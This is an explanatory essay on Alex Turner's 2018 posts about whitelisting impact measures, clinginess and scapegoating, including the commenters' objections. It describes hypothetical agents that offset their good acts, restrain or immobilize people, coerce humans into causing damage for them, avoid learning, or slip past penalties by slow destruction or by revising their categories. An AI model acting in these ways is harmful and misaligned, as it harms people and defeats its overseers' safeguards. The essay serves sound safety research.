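# Alex Turner's 2018 posts on whitelisting and clinginess in impact measures

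## Side effects and impact measures

In June 2018 Alex Turner, then a graduate student, published two posts on how to keep an artificial agent from damaging its surroundings while it pursues a goal. Both appeared under the username TurnTrout on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the early discussion of AI safety took place. "Worrying about the Vase" (16 June) proposed whitelisting, which gives the agent a list of permitted changes and penalizes every other change. In the same post Turner pointed out that whitelisting gives the agent an incentive to restrain other people as well as itself, a serious fault he called clinginess. "Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures" (30 June) proposed a fix, but Turner pointed out that it was flawed too. By September he had moved to a different idea, attainable utility preservation.

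Turner worked on whitelisting in his spare time, for perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months, while doing research on computational molecule design and finishing his coursework. He later recalled that the core idea came within an hour of starting to think about the problem. The second post grew out of a comment on the first. Turner ran through scenarios on a flight, had his solution after about five hours, and spent another eight writing it up.

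He published it on the closing day of round three of the AI Alignment Prize, a contest that the researcher Paul Christiano funded. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran the contest, announced the results on 15 July. Of the 12 participants, Vanessa Kosoy won the first prize of $7,500 for a research agenda based on learning theory, and Turner won the second prize of $2,500 for his two posts. The judges said they were especially pleased with the discussion the posts had generated, and some of the best objections to whitelisting are in the comments.

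### The vase

The vase in Turner's title comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its examples concern agents, which are systems that observe their situation, act, and observe what follows. In reinforcement learning, designers train an agent by giving it a number, the reward, after each action, and the agent learns whatever behavior brings the most reward over time. A utility function is more general. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent picks actions that lead to high numbers. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. The robot will probably break the vase, because going around it takes time and breaking it doesn't reduce the reward.

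Designers could penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but it might also short out a socket or gouge the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every such disruption in advance. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so an agent that maximizes it may do major damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. They also had reason to expect such disruptions to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and a disturbance is more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it. The same kinds of damage also recur across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example, so one general remedy might work for many tasks.

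Side effects can come from pursuing a goal too thoroughly, as well as from taking shortcuts. In his second post, Turner imagined an agent whose goal is a full cauldron of water. It could just fill the cauldron, or it could also flood the room. The second plan is slightly better by the agent's own standard, because a submerged cauldron has fewer ways of becoming less than full.

Researchers usually test ideas about side effects in a gridworld, a small simulated board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of them in which the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. In the one for side effects, a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to a place from which the agent can still move it back. The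 reward differs between the two routes only because of their length. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points for a box in the corner. Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning agents on such problems. Both became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score, as one would expect, since nothing in their design addressed it. Researchers still use the basic set-up. *HarvestBench* (2026) gives agents built on language models a task in which sparing animals uses extra fuel and the stated objectives never mention the harm.

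### Adding a price for change

The first remedy that Amodei and colleagues considered was to charge the agent for changing its environment. Turner calls a rule of this kind an impact measure. In Turner's definition it is a way to evaluate and penalize change in the world, which designers lay over the agent's utility function as an extra precaution and do not substitute for it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, give the general form, which in words is:

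total reward = task reward − β × (deviation of the present state from a baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world the designers choose for comparison, and β is a number that sets how heavily deviation from it counts. Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain what β has to achieve. A robot crossing a room should not break a vase it can walk around, but a robot making an omelette should break the eggs, because it can't make one otherwise.

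One penalty can handle both cases. Suppose each task is worth 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and the detour around the vase takes two extra steps. If a broken vase counts as one unit of deviation, the detour is the better choice for any β above 2. If the omelette takes three eggs, at one unit each, cooking is still worthwhile as long as β stays below about 16.7. Between those values, the agent spares the vase and breaks the eggs without being told which it may break. This range narrows as detours get longer and as tasks require more change, and in some cases no value of β works for both.

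Recent experiments on language-model agents suggest how such penalties affect useful behavior as well as harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant favors, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the share of risky favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the rate at which agents granted favors from 77.5% to 70.5%. *RLVP* (2026) reports that a penalty on specific, checkable actions reduced destructive ones sixfold compared with training on outcomes alone, while the agent issued more productive commands than before. In both cases, the designers knew which harm they were penalizing. An impact measure is meant to cover harms nobody anticipated, so it needs a general definition of how much the world has changed and a baseline to measure that change against.

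### Distance, and distance from what

One crude way to measure impact is to add up how far every particle has moved. Turner used this measure, total particle displacement, as his example of one that fails. It is impossible to compute, but it has more serious problems. It isn't limited to Earth, so the random motion of particles all over the universe would swamp anything that happened in one room. It also doesn't track what people care about, since tipping out a truckload of gravel moves far more matter than cutting a ventilator's power cable.

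An impact measure also depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent is penalized for every change, whoever caused it. Amodei and colleagues saw that such an agent would resist the natural course of events and the actions of other agents. Krakovna and colleagues later produced this behavior in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal, which is elsewhere, just as fast without touching the dish. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, agents under two of the three deviation measures took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change.

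The usual remedy is the inaction baseline, which compares the world with how it would have been by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. Turner calls this the naive counterfactual. The customer eats the sushi in that imagined history too, so the agent is not penalized for the meal. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline removed the interference for all the measures they tried. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the approach as common in work on side effects. However, "doing nothing" is harder to define than it looks. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot that suddenly stops moving while holding a heavy box is not being passive.

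A worse problem is that distance is symmetrical. Suppose the agent breaks a vase that would have stood safely on its shelf, or catches one that was about to fall. In each case the world ends up one vase away from the inaction baseline, so breaking and saving receive the same penalty. Turner took this point from Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, an article that appeared ten days before his first post. It has a harmful consequence that she called offsetting.

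In her example, a vase sits on a conveyor belt. If the agent does nothing, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. The agent's task is to take the vase off the belt, for which it receives 50 points. But the vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so after rescuing it the agent is penalized at every step for the difference. In a 20-step episode, an agent that rescues the vase at step 3 and leaves it alone is penalized for the remaining 17 steps. If it puts the vase back on the belt instead, the vase breaks and the world matches the baseline again, so the penalties stop and the agent keeps its 50 points.

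When Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in this environment, several penalties that used the inaction baseline led to this behavior. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is ideal, so the penalties caused the harm. In Turner's version of the example, an agent cures cancer and then kills an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low.

An inaction baseline does not always lead to offsetting. Some penalties in the experiment applied only to losses that the agent could not reverse, and agents with those penalties left the rescued vase off the belt. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the rescue incurred no penalty and there was nothing to offset. The problem arises when the measure penalizes the agent for the good it was supposed to do. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2017 that when inaction leads to a bad result, an agent may avoid its task, or complete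 the task and then restore the bad result.

### What an impact measure is for

Under the first post, a commenter asked whether any of this would matter in the long run, since some tasks people will want to give a powerful AI, such as "make money" and "win this war", inherently have many side effects. To make money acceptably, an AI has to know that exploiting a quirk of the stock market is fine but hacking a bank is not, and that its product should not sway elections except in legitimate ways. To win a war acceptably, it has to protect civilians without valuing their lives so highly that an enemy can become unbeatable by hiding behind them. An AI that can make these distinctions must already have a detailed model of its user's values. That model would also let it carry a box past a vase without breaking it, so it would not need a separate method for avoiding side effects.

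Turner replied that this assumes an AI whose goals fully match ours. He agreed that with such an AI we would need nothing else, but we may not know whether we have one, so we might want off-switches and impact measures "for extra safety". He added that very large side effects tend to go with extreme solutions, of which the flooded room is a mild example. An impact penalty steers the agent away from those solutions, which limits the damage if its goal is wrong.

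The commenter accepted this as a description of a backup mechanism but fairly objected that others had not presented the idea this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats avoiding side effects as a primary safeguard, and two other discussions the commenter had found treated low impact as a way to get useful work out of advanced AI before anyone knows how to give it the right values. The post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* makes the related point that some criticism of impact measures may fault them for failing to do something they were never meant to do.

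Another participant in the thread responded to the objection by suggesting that the AI might list a plan's effects in terms that humans understand, check them against a scoring function, and confirm that no further consequences remained unexplained. For wars, the participant thought it would be better to set specific military objectives. The original commenter doubted that a scoring function could tell a useful gadget from a Ponzi scheme without being a full account of human values. The other participant replied that the function could be more cautious than that, for instance by ruling out both causing a thing and preventing it, but did not say how to build one.

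For tasks like these the objection seems right. A β low enough to let an agent win a war also allows a great deal of destruction that winning did not require, and no general measure of distance can separate the necessary destruction from the unnecessary. Turner's defense works in a narrower set of cases, where a modest plan would do the job and the worry is that the agent's goal contains a mistake its designers have not noticed. In those cases the penalty can work without identifying the mistake, as long as it makes drastic plans score poorly and adds no bad incentives of its own. Turner states this condition himself, writing that the risk is bounded only if the measure is satisfactory and conservative, "which whitelisting is not yet".

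## Whitelisting: penalizing every change that is not on a list

If designers forget to put a change on Turner's whitelist, the agent only misses an opportunity, whereas with a list of forbidden changes, the agent may make a change they forgot to forbid. One commenter pointed out that computer security favors whitelists for the same reason.

### How the penalty works

The agent divides what it observes into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class, such as vase, chair or phone. Designers show it demonstrations, for example videos of other agents making acceptable changes, and every change of class in the demonstrations goes on the whitelist. The agent then compares its beliefs about each object before and after every step. If its action moved probability from one class to another and that change is not on the whitelist, the agent loses reward in proportion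 to the amount moved.

Suppose a robot assigns an object a 0.8 probability of being a vase and 0.2 of being shards. After bumping into the object and looking again, it assigns 0.1 to vase and 0.9 to shards, so 0.7 of probability has moved from vase to shards. If vase → shards is not on the list, the penalty is 0.7 times β, the weight on the penalty. In the earlier example, the detour around the vase lost the robot 2 points, so it will take the detour whenever β is above about 2.9. If the object had been an egg and the demonstrations had included egg → omelette, a 0.7 shift from egg to omelette would have brought no penalty.

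With more than two classes, designers also need a rule for matching losses of probability to gains. If vase and bowl both lose probability while shards and dust both gain it, those changes alone don't determine how much moved from vase to shards.

The list stays short because it covers kinds of change rather than whole states of the world. Ten objects that can each belong to any of five classes have nearly ten million possible combinations, but only 20 possible changes from one class to another. Designers can also combine the list with the inaction baseline by giving each change a quota equal to the number of times it would have happened without the agent. If a shelf is about to collapse and break three vases whatever the agent does, the first three breakages are not penalized.

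A whitelist can also block some ways of cheating at a task. Turner imagines an agent that has to find the shortest path of blue tiles to a goal and has a can of blue spray paint. An ordinary agent may learn to paint red tiles blue. Whitelisting would penalize the agent for every tile it painted, unless red tile → blue tile were on the list.

### Direction and chains

Each entry on the list allows a change in one direction only. In an example that Turner quotes from Taylor and colleagues, a robot building a house for a homeless family should not destroy nearby houses for their materials. A list that includes lumber → house but not house → lumber lets the robot build the house but penalizes it for tearing others down. Likewise, if the list includes only shards → vase, the robot can mend a vase without penalty but is penalized for breaking one.

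It is less clear whether the agent may turn a into c when the list includes a → b and b → c but not a → c. Turner wrote that the whitelist is provably closed under transitivity, which would permit this. A commenter objected that this holds only if the agent can make both changes and doesn't mind the effort, since going through b may be much harder than going straight to c. Turner agreed and explained that he had meant that people who accept both steps should not object to the whole change happening over time. The commenter suggested adding every such direct change to the list, which is easy to compute. Turner accepted this, though he thought it would be trickier in a latent space.

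The shortcuts do prevent the agent from being penalized just because it did not look often enough to see an object pass through b. But Turner's premise about preferences is doubtful, because a list of classes leaves out the context of the demonstrations. People who are happy to see bread become crumbs at dinner, and crumbs become garbage afterwards, have not agreed to a robot throwing out fresh bread.

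### Measuring how close a change is to a permitted one

Classes are a crude way to sort objects. A list that permits filling a mug has no bearing on a cup unless someone adds a separate entry. Turner therefore proposed a second version that uses a latent space, a learned numerical space in which each object is a point and similar objects should lie close together. A change is then a move from a point z1 to a point z2, and the whitelist records the start and end points of the changes in the demonstrations. One possible score for a new change is:

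dissimilarity(z1, z2) = the least value, over all whitelisted changes, of d(z1, start) + d(z2, end)

Here d is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose the whitelist's only entry is (0,0) → (1,0). A move from (0,1) to (1,0) scores 1, because its start is 1 away from the permitted start and its end matches exactly. The permitted change made backward, from (1,0) to (0,0), scores 2, because its start and end are each 1 away from the permitted ones. Turner suggests picturing the whitelisted changes as one-way wormholes. The score counts the distance from an object's start to the entrance and from the exit to its end, but not the trip through.

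The formula measures how unfamiliar a change is, not how large it is. With the same one-entry list, an object that moves only from (0,1) to (0,1.01) scores about 2.4, more than in either case above, so a scuff on a vase could receive a larger penalty than a drastic change that resembles a permitted one. Designers could avoid this by also calculating the direct distance the object moves and using whichever penalty is smaller. The scuff would then score 0.01. But the backward change would score 1 instead of 2, so this fix gives up some of the protection that comes from taking a change's direction into account. All of this depends on whether nearby points represent similar objects, which Turner said needed further investigation.

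### The grid-world test

Turner tested the class-based version on 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to 5×5 cells. He compared a standard Q-learning agent with one that also had a whitelist. Q-learning agents learn by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Both agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and neither had an explicit penalty for breaking things. Turner simulated the agents' vision instead of giving them real images, drawing their confidence in an object's true class from a bell curve centered on 0.8. He raised the curve's standard deviation from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025. A Bayesian method discounted shifts in belief that were probably noise.

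The plain agent broke more than 80 objects at every noise level and always reached the goal. The whitelisting agent broke almost none. It also completed every level at moderate noise, but as the noise increased it failed up to about 10 of the 100. These failures are roughly what one would expect, because at the highest setting two readings of an untouched vase typically differ by about 0.25, so the agent often has evidence of a breakage that never happened.

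When the agent misidentified objects, it failed tasks rather than breaking vases, which is encouraging because a safeguard ought to fail in that direction. Beyond that, the test shows only that the penalty works when the agent already has the right object classes and every harm is a change between them. A hand-written penalty for breaking objects would probably have worked just as well. Whitelisting is supposed to be better at preventing harms that nobody thought of, but a 5×5 grid with a few known objects contains no such harms.

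### Changes the list misses

Turner listed the method's assumptions and said he was not asserting that any of them hold. The world must divide into discrete objects, although a field or the sky doesn't seem to be one, and a tree is also part of a forest. The agent's ontology, its set of objects and categories, must capture most harms at least indirectly. For example, pollution might not be penalized at first but might lead to many penalized changes later. Finally, the ontology must stay the same.

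Several of Turner's own examples break these assumptions. If an agent passes a strong magnet over a hard drive, the data is lost, but the drive is still a hard drive, so the agent is not penalized. Turner did not see how to represent the loss even in a latent space. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) studies a related problem, unintended changes to what agents know or believe, and describes a way for a reinforcement learner to avoid harmful ones in some cases. Wiping a drive is not quite such a case, since the lost data may include records that nobody had read.

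Whitelisting also misses changes in an object's position, because a box that an agent has pushed into a corner for good is still a box. One commenter pointed out that people sometimes drop objects where nobody can get them back, and Turner replied that he hadn't thought of this. He was inclined to leave the problem to the agent's main goal, which should include some concern for the effort of retrieving things. That is a weak answer, because the safeguard is supposed to help when the main goal is wrong.

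The commenter proposed a middle category for objects that an agent may handle as long as they keep working, such as a book that must stay legible and within reach. Turner thought this would replace a simple rule against doing unknown things to unknown objects with the much larger task of learning what each object is for. He preferred a cautious boundary that rules out some good outcomes along with many more bad ones.

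The noise correction also creates a loophole. Suppose the shift from 0.8 to 0.1 happens in 70 steps of 0.01. Each step is small enough to pass for noise, so the agent can destroy the vase slowly with little penalty. Turner replied that the problem disappears if an advanced agent's beliefs are accurate enough to need no correction, because the 70 small shifts would then add up to the same 0.7 as one large one. But an agent with imperfect vision still needs the correction, or it would be penalized for every small fluctuation in its beliefs. A related problem is that the agent could start something harmful, look away, and then treat the result as a new object with no history when it looks back.

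An agent may also revise its categories, or ontology. Suppose floor → tiles is not on the list, so the agent has a reason not to break up the floor. If it later comes to represent the floor as many separate tiles, prying one up no longer changes the class of anything. Turner first thought that a revised ontology should give the same worlds the same scores as before, then found that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written at length about this idea. The idea is only a requirement that a solution must meet. Turner thought it would be hard to prove that a whitelist keeps its meaning through such revisions, even if designers knew how the old categories map onto the new. Another commenter doubted that designers could identify which part of an AI system is its ontology.

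A short whitelist could lock people into a tolerable but mediocre future, because many good changes will never have appeared in a demonstration. Turner suggested letting the agent propose additions. The agent would have to be indifferent to whether they were approved, since otherwise it would have a reason to manipulate whoever decides.

### Generalizing from examples

A longer list would help only if the agent could extend it sensibly from a limited set of examples. One commenter raised the case of painting tiles. To express "you may paint any tile", the list must include red → blue, blue → red, red → yellow and so on. With ten colors that makes 90 entries, and the demonstrations won't contain them all, so the agent has to generalize. But if it can learn from red tile → blue tile that the reverse is fine, an agent that controls traffic lights might learn the same about red light → green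 light.

Turner conceded the point. He said that one might have to accept some penalty for painting tiles. Using a latent space would lower the penalty but not remove it. He did not see how to get reasonable generalization here, and was unsure how much it mattered.

The formula makes this difficult. Reversing a whitelisted change scores twice the distance between its two end points, or less if another entry on the list is a closer match. If no other entry is closer, and red and blue tiles are as far apart as red and green lights, both reversals get the same score. If the learned space reflects appearance, red and green lights may lie very close together, since most of the object is the same, so switching between them in either direction would incur almost no penalty. The danger comes from how drivers respond to the lights, which neither version of the whitelist represents.

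### Asking the user

Turner suggested that when examples run out, an agent might notice that one forbidden change was blocking many otherwise rewarding plans, and ask permission for it. In the same year, Zhang, Durfee and Singh worked out such a method in detail in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They describe the world by its features, such as the state of each door, carpet and box. The agent may change some features freely, must never change others, and does not know whether it may change the rest. It leaves the unknown ones alone until the user tells it otherwise. It looks for the best plan that never enters a state in which a forbidden or unknown feature differs from its starting value, however much reward an exception would bring.

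Such a plan may be slow, so the agent may ask the user one question about a limited number of features. It first discards features that could not affect its plans. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and either moving one of two boxes or walking around them. The room has another box and another door, but the best plan would not touch either of them whatever the user permitted, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. For each remaining question, the agent calculates the most it could lose by not having asked a better one, and it asks the question with the smallest such loss.

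Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. The method always found the best question by that standard, and found it faster than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over simpler ways of choosing was largest when the robot could ask about four features and ten were relevant. But the robot needs a complete model of its world, and in the worst case the number of plans it must compute doubles with each additional relevant feature.

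When a commenter asked what his approach offered over this one, Turner answered that his agent works out for itself what counts as an effect, whereas the other approach needs someone to list every feature in advance and decide, for instance, whether a door that is ajar counts as open. This is an advantage in a messy environment. But a list of features can include the position of a box or the contents of a hard drive, which Turner's classes miss.

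Turner also said that his method works in worlds with an element of chance and that he did not see how to extend theirs to such worlds. Their equations already allow for chance, but the agent must avoid any action with even a tiny probability of changing a forbidden feature. In a realistic setting, that may leave it with nothing it can do.

His agent can still act in that situation, because it can accept an unlisted effect in exchange for enough reward. But with β at 3, the penalty for breaking the vase in the earlier example is only 2.1 points, so a task worth 50 points would justify breaking 23 such vases. The strict rule seems better when a mistake would do great harm and the user is available to answer questions. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh turned to agents that have no plan they know to be safe. They wanted such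 an agent to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

### Demski's objection

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski thought the post's approach could help with housecleaning robots but would stop working somewhere short of superintelligence. He argued that any rough measure of impact will fail once an agent is capable enough, because the agent will find unintended ways to score low. He thought the important problem was to define low impact precisely enough to prevent this. He also feared that methods that work only on weaker systems would give people a false sense of security.

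Some of Demski's objections concern the details. If the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent has no reason to stop all the vases from falling over after it has finished. If it also covers later effects, the agent may try to hold everything still, or cure a patient and then kill them, because a living patient will go on to cause many unlisted changes. Demski also noticed that penalizing changes in belief gives the agent a reason to learn as little as possible. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to contain a vase or shards. If the agent opens it and finds shards, 0.5 of probability moves from vase to shards, and the agent receives half the penalty for breaking a vase.

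Turner had noticed this too, but treated it as part of the separate problem of getting agents to want accurate beliefs. He seems to have dismissed it too quickly, because the problem comes from his definition of an effect. To fix it, the agent would have to compare what it now thinks the object is with what it now thinks the object was before, so that a discovery about the past no longer counts as a change. Turner had a better answer to another of Demski's worries, that an agent already sure of what it will do could count the consequences as no change. The penalty compares the agent's beliefs about the world at one step with its beliefs at the next, so whether the agent expected the result doesn't matter.

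They spent longer on whether such work should be done at all. Turner argued that research is usually incremental, and that readers who first find whitelisting convincing and then see how it fails will understand the problem better. Demski replied that funders and other outsiders might be unable to tell this kind of work from research on extinction risk. He said he would not have objected if Turner had presented whitelisting as something interesting that doesn't work, but he was bothered by Turner's confidence that it "contributes meaningfully" to safety in the short and medium term. Demski later apologized for his tone.

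Turner had said in the post that he doubted the method would scale, so they mostly agreed on that point. The claim about the near term needed more support. A household robot already has to deal with hard drives, misplaced objects and changes that no demonstration covered, but the only evidence that whitelisting would help it came from the small grids.

Demski thought clinginess was the most damning of the faults Turner had listed, because a safeguard should not spoil an AI whose goals are already right, and whitelisting would give such an AI a reason to limit everyone's effects on the world. Turner himself had ranked clinginess among the hardest of the problems. Elsewhere in the comments, he wrote that whitelisting comes close to what we want when the agent is alone in its environment, but does not account for other people's freedom to act.

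## Clinginess and scapegoating: whose effects should count

Whitelisting makes an agent clingy, or inclined to restrain other people as well as itself, because the penalty depends on what happens to objects and, in its simplest form, applies no matter who caused the change. Suppose a family breaks or uses up ten things a week in ways that no demonstration covered. With β at 3, the household robot loses 30 points a week, so within two weeks it has lost more than a 50-point task was worth. It could prevent some of this loss by locking the cupboards, which would take only a few steps.

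Turner called the extreme case stasis. The agent puts every relevant object, including people, into some protected state and then pursues its goal around them. He thought a whitelisting agent would at least have no reason to take people apart for materials, since that change would not be on the list. But an immobilized person is still a person, so stasis may bring no penalty. Demski feared that the agent would kill the patients it cured. In a comment under "Worrying about the Vase", Turner said he expected it to put them in stasis instead. He thought a nearly correct goal and a well-chosen β might prevent this, but a safeguard can't rely on the goal being nearly correct.

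### The forest fire

The obvious remedy, penalizing the agent only for what it causes, is difficult to apply. To show why, Turner imagined a small forest fire in California and asked at what point a person can say they didn't start it. They might light it themselves, or do something that leads to it at some distance in time or space. They might persuade someone else to light it, or incite someone without meaning to. They might set off a longer chain of events that convinces someone to light it. Or a trivial act of theirs might have a butterfly effect that starts the fire, or that leads someone else to start it, whether or not that person was already inclined to.

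In every case the fire happens if the person acts and doesn't happen otherwise. Turner suggested that people regard some of these fires as beyond their control because they can't foresee them. An agent that knew all the consequences of its actions would have no such excuse, and would have a reason to guard against every fire its actions might lead to, including those that people light.

Foresight can't be the only difference, though. A teacher may know that one pupil will misuse a chemistry lesson, but the pupil still chooses to do it. The test of whether the fire would have happened anyway doesn't account for that choice.

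### Reactions and the inaction baseline

A commenter on the first post suggested using the inaction baseline, which worked in the sushi experiment. That baseline fails when people react to the agent. For example, an AI that discovers a cure for cancer might keep it secret, because doctors who learned of it would cure people who stay ill in the baseline. Turner agreed this could happen and thought worse failures were more likely. He wrote that people want to be free to respond to what the agent does, not just to act as they would have without it.

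Turner's problem arises when the agent has a task and must act, a case that a later proof about interference does not cover. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally defined an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, with the task reward set to zero so that only the safeguard remains, some course of action scores better than the default, such as doing nothing. They proved that their own safeguard, which uses an inaction baseline, creates no such incentive in a deterministic environment. But an agent with no task does best by doing nothing, so nobody has anything to react to.

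Turner also questioned the assumption that little happens in the inaction baseline. If an AI did nothing, its makers would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another, so the baseline would include whatever the replacement did.

### Three settings

In his second post, Turner tries to take people's choices into account. His setup has two players, a human H, who can stand for everyone else, and a machine M, and each makes a choice every turn. Turner assumes that M can identify every relevant agent around it. He thought this would be hard to guarantee but saw no way to avoid assuming it. M can also reason about what each agent would have done in other circumstances, and it perfectly predicts everyone's actions and their consequences. M has a good way of dividing the world into objects, and side effects are discrete events that happen to particular objects. These assumptions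 are unrealistic, but they set aside most of whitelisting's other problems to isolate the question of responsibility.

Each of Turner's rules takes the effects in one imagined history and removes those that also occur in another. The formulas below are reconstructions from his description.

In the simplest setting each player chooses once. Turner illustrates it with a hand hovering over two buttons. One razes a city for a gain of 0.001 in utility, and the other does not. M pays for:

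effects(H acts, M acts) − effects(H acts, M does nothing)

This is the inaction baseline, and it works here because H has no later turn in which to react.

In the next setting both players choose repeatedly, but no action changes what either can do later or what those later actions lead to. Suppose M presses a button, and H sees this and presses another that floods a basement. Under the inaction baseline H would have seen nothing and pressed nothing, so M pays for the flood. Turner's rule makes H react in both histories:

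effects(H reacts to M's plan, M follows its plan) − effects(H reacts to M's plan, M does nothing)

H now floods the basement in both histories, so M is penalized only for what its own button did. The second history is odd because H reacts to something that never happened, but H's button works whether or not it happened.

In the general case, M's actions can change H's options. Suppose M pushes a vase to the left, and H, who could not have broken it otherwise, chooses to break it. If M does nothing, the vase stays where it was, and H breaks nothing even when behaving as though M had pushed it. The breakage occurs only in the history where M acts, so M is penalized for H's decision.

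Turner's answer is the iterative counterfactual, which makes a new comparison at each step. One version that fits his example charges M, at each step t, for:

effects(H reacts to M's first t − 1 actions, M acts through step t) − effects(H reacts to M's first t − 1 actions, M stops after step t − 1)

For the vase, the comparisons are:

| Step | M acts through this step | M stops before this step | Effects only if M acts |
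|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M pushes the vase. H has seen no action yet and leaves it alone. | M does nothing. H leaves the vase alone. | The vase moves. |
| 2 | M waits. H has seen the push and breaks the vase. | M has stopped. H has seen the push and breaks the vase. | None |

Neither history contains H's reaction to the push at step 1, and both contain it at step 2, so M is never penalized for it. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps but not with the number of people H stands for.

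This version can still penalize M for an effect that never happens. Suppose M pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. At step 1, this version compares a history in which M pushes the vase and then stops, so the vase breaks, with one in which M never touches it. It therefore penalizes M for a breakage that M's next action prevents. To fix this, Turner added the condition that an effect counts only if it also happens at the same time under M's full plan.

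The condition creates a new risk. If someone switches M off between the push and the catch, the vase breaks, even though the plan was not penalized for breaking it. Turner later wrote that an impact measure should penalize plans that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent partway through.

Exact matching also stops M from avoiding a penalty for damage just because a disaster was coming anyway. If an asteroid is about to hit Earth, M can cause an impact without penalty only if that impact hits the same objects in the same way and at the same moment as the asteroid would have. But an agent that merely delays the asteroid by a minute is then penalized for the whole impact.

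### The trade-off

The iterative counterfactual removes clinginess under these assumptions, but it fails if M can influence H. Suppose that at step 1 M threatens to hurt H unless H breaks the vase. H has not yet heard the threat in either history at step 1, and has heard it in both at step 2. The breakage cancels out exactly as it did after the push, and M pays nothing for it. Turner later called this scapegoating. His trade-off rests on three premises:

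1. If M pays for every effect that would not have happened without it, it pays for people's reactions, so it gains by restraining them.
2. If M does not pay for what H does, it gains by getting H to cause the effects it wants.
3. M can influence what H does.

According to Turner, M might exert this influence through threats if it can't physically reach H, and through more direct coercion if it can. The third premise fails if M can't reach H and H is known to be indifferent to every outcome, because threats would then have no effect, but real people care about some outcomes.

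The iterative counterfactual meets Demski's demand that a safeguard should not spoil an AI whose goals are already right. Turner thought that such an AI would stay aligned and would protect objects from people only as far as its own plans required. But the measure gives little protection if the AI's goals are wrong and it can manipulate people into doing damage for it.

### Whether the way out needs a value judgment

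M could avoid both faults if its penalty covered reactions it had coerced but not those that people chose freely. Turner suspected that telling them apart would require difficult value judgments about acceptable influence. Earlier that month he had thought it unlikely that responsibility was too entangled with ethics for a compact solution, but after working on the problem he was slightly more pessimistic. He had no proof, but he asked how one could distinguish, without appealing to values, between M making H break a vase at gunpoint and M doing something and H then deciding to break a vase for some reason.

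Tracing causes isn't enough to distinguish coercion from free choice. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure of how much of an action's effect passes through other agents' responses. In both of Turner's cases the breakage happens entirely through H, so this measure alone can't distinguish the two cases.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes removing the agent's incentive to control "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those that are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to say what we want. A person's political beliefs are one example. If H's choices counted as delicate, M would have nothing to gain from a threat. Designers would have to decide what is delicate instead of judging each influence separately. If they included all of H's choices, M would also lose its incentive to persuade H to leave a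 house with a gas leak.

Threats may be easier to identify than other kinds of manipulation. One could say that M threatens H when M makes refusing worse for H than it would have been if M had stayed away. This definition covers the gunpoint case without a general theory of acceptable influence. But it requires information about what H wants, which an impact measure was supposed not to need, and it doesn't cover lies or flattery. Turner's suspicion therefore seems right about manipulation in general, though threats may be easier to judge than he feared.

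An impact measure may need values even when no other people are involved. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that current measures need some notion of how good or bad an effect is. For example, one chemical reaction may produce toxic waste and another harmless waste, and measuring only the size of their effects doesn't show which is better.

### Objections in the comments

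A commenter on the second post argued that the iterative counterfactual would miss delayed effects. If M puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks a few steps later, and by then the breakage is part of the baseline. M would incur a penalty only if the whitelist left out putting a vase on a belt. But in a vase factory that action may be acceptable, because the belt takes the vase to the next stage. The whitelist would therefore have to account in detail for what each action leads to in each task.

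Turner replied that the criticism was fair to the post as written. He had meant both histories to extend indefinitely at every step, so that when M puts the vase on the belt, the comparison already includes the breakage. He agreed that predicting every remote consequence is demanding, but he wanted to explore a solution without practical limits. Krakovna and colleagues use a similar device in a later version of their paper on relative reachability.

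Looking ahead in this way still misses some delayed effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open a door to go to a store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. Under an ordinary step-wise penalty, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing it.

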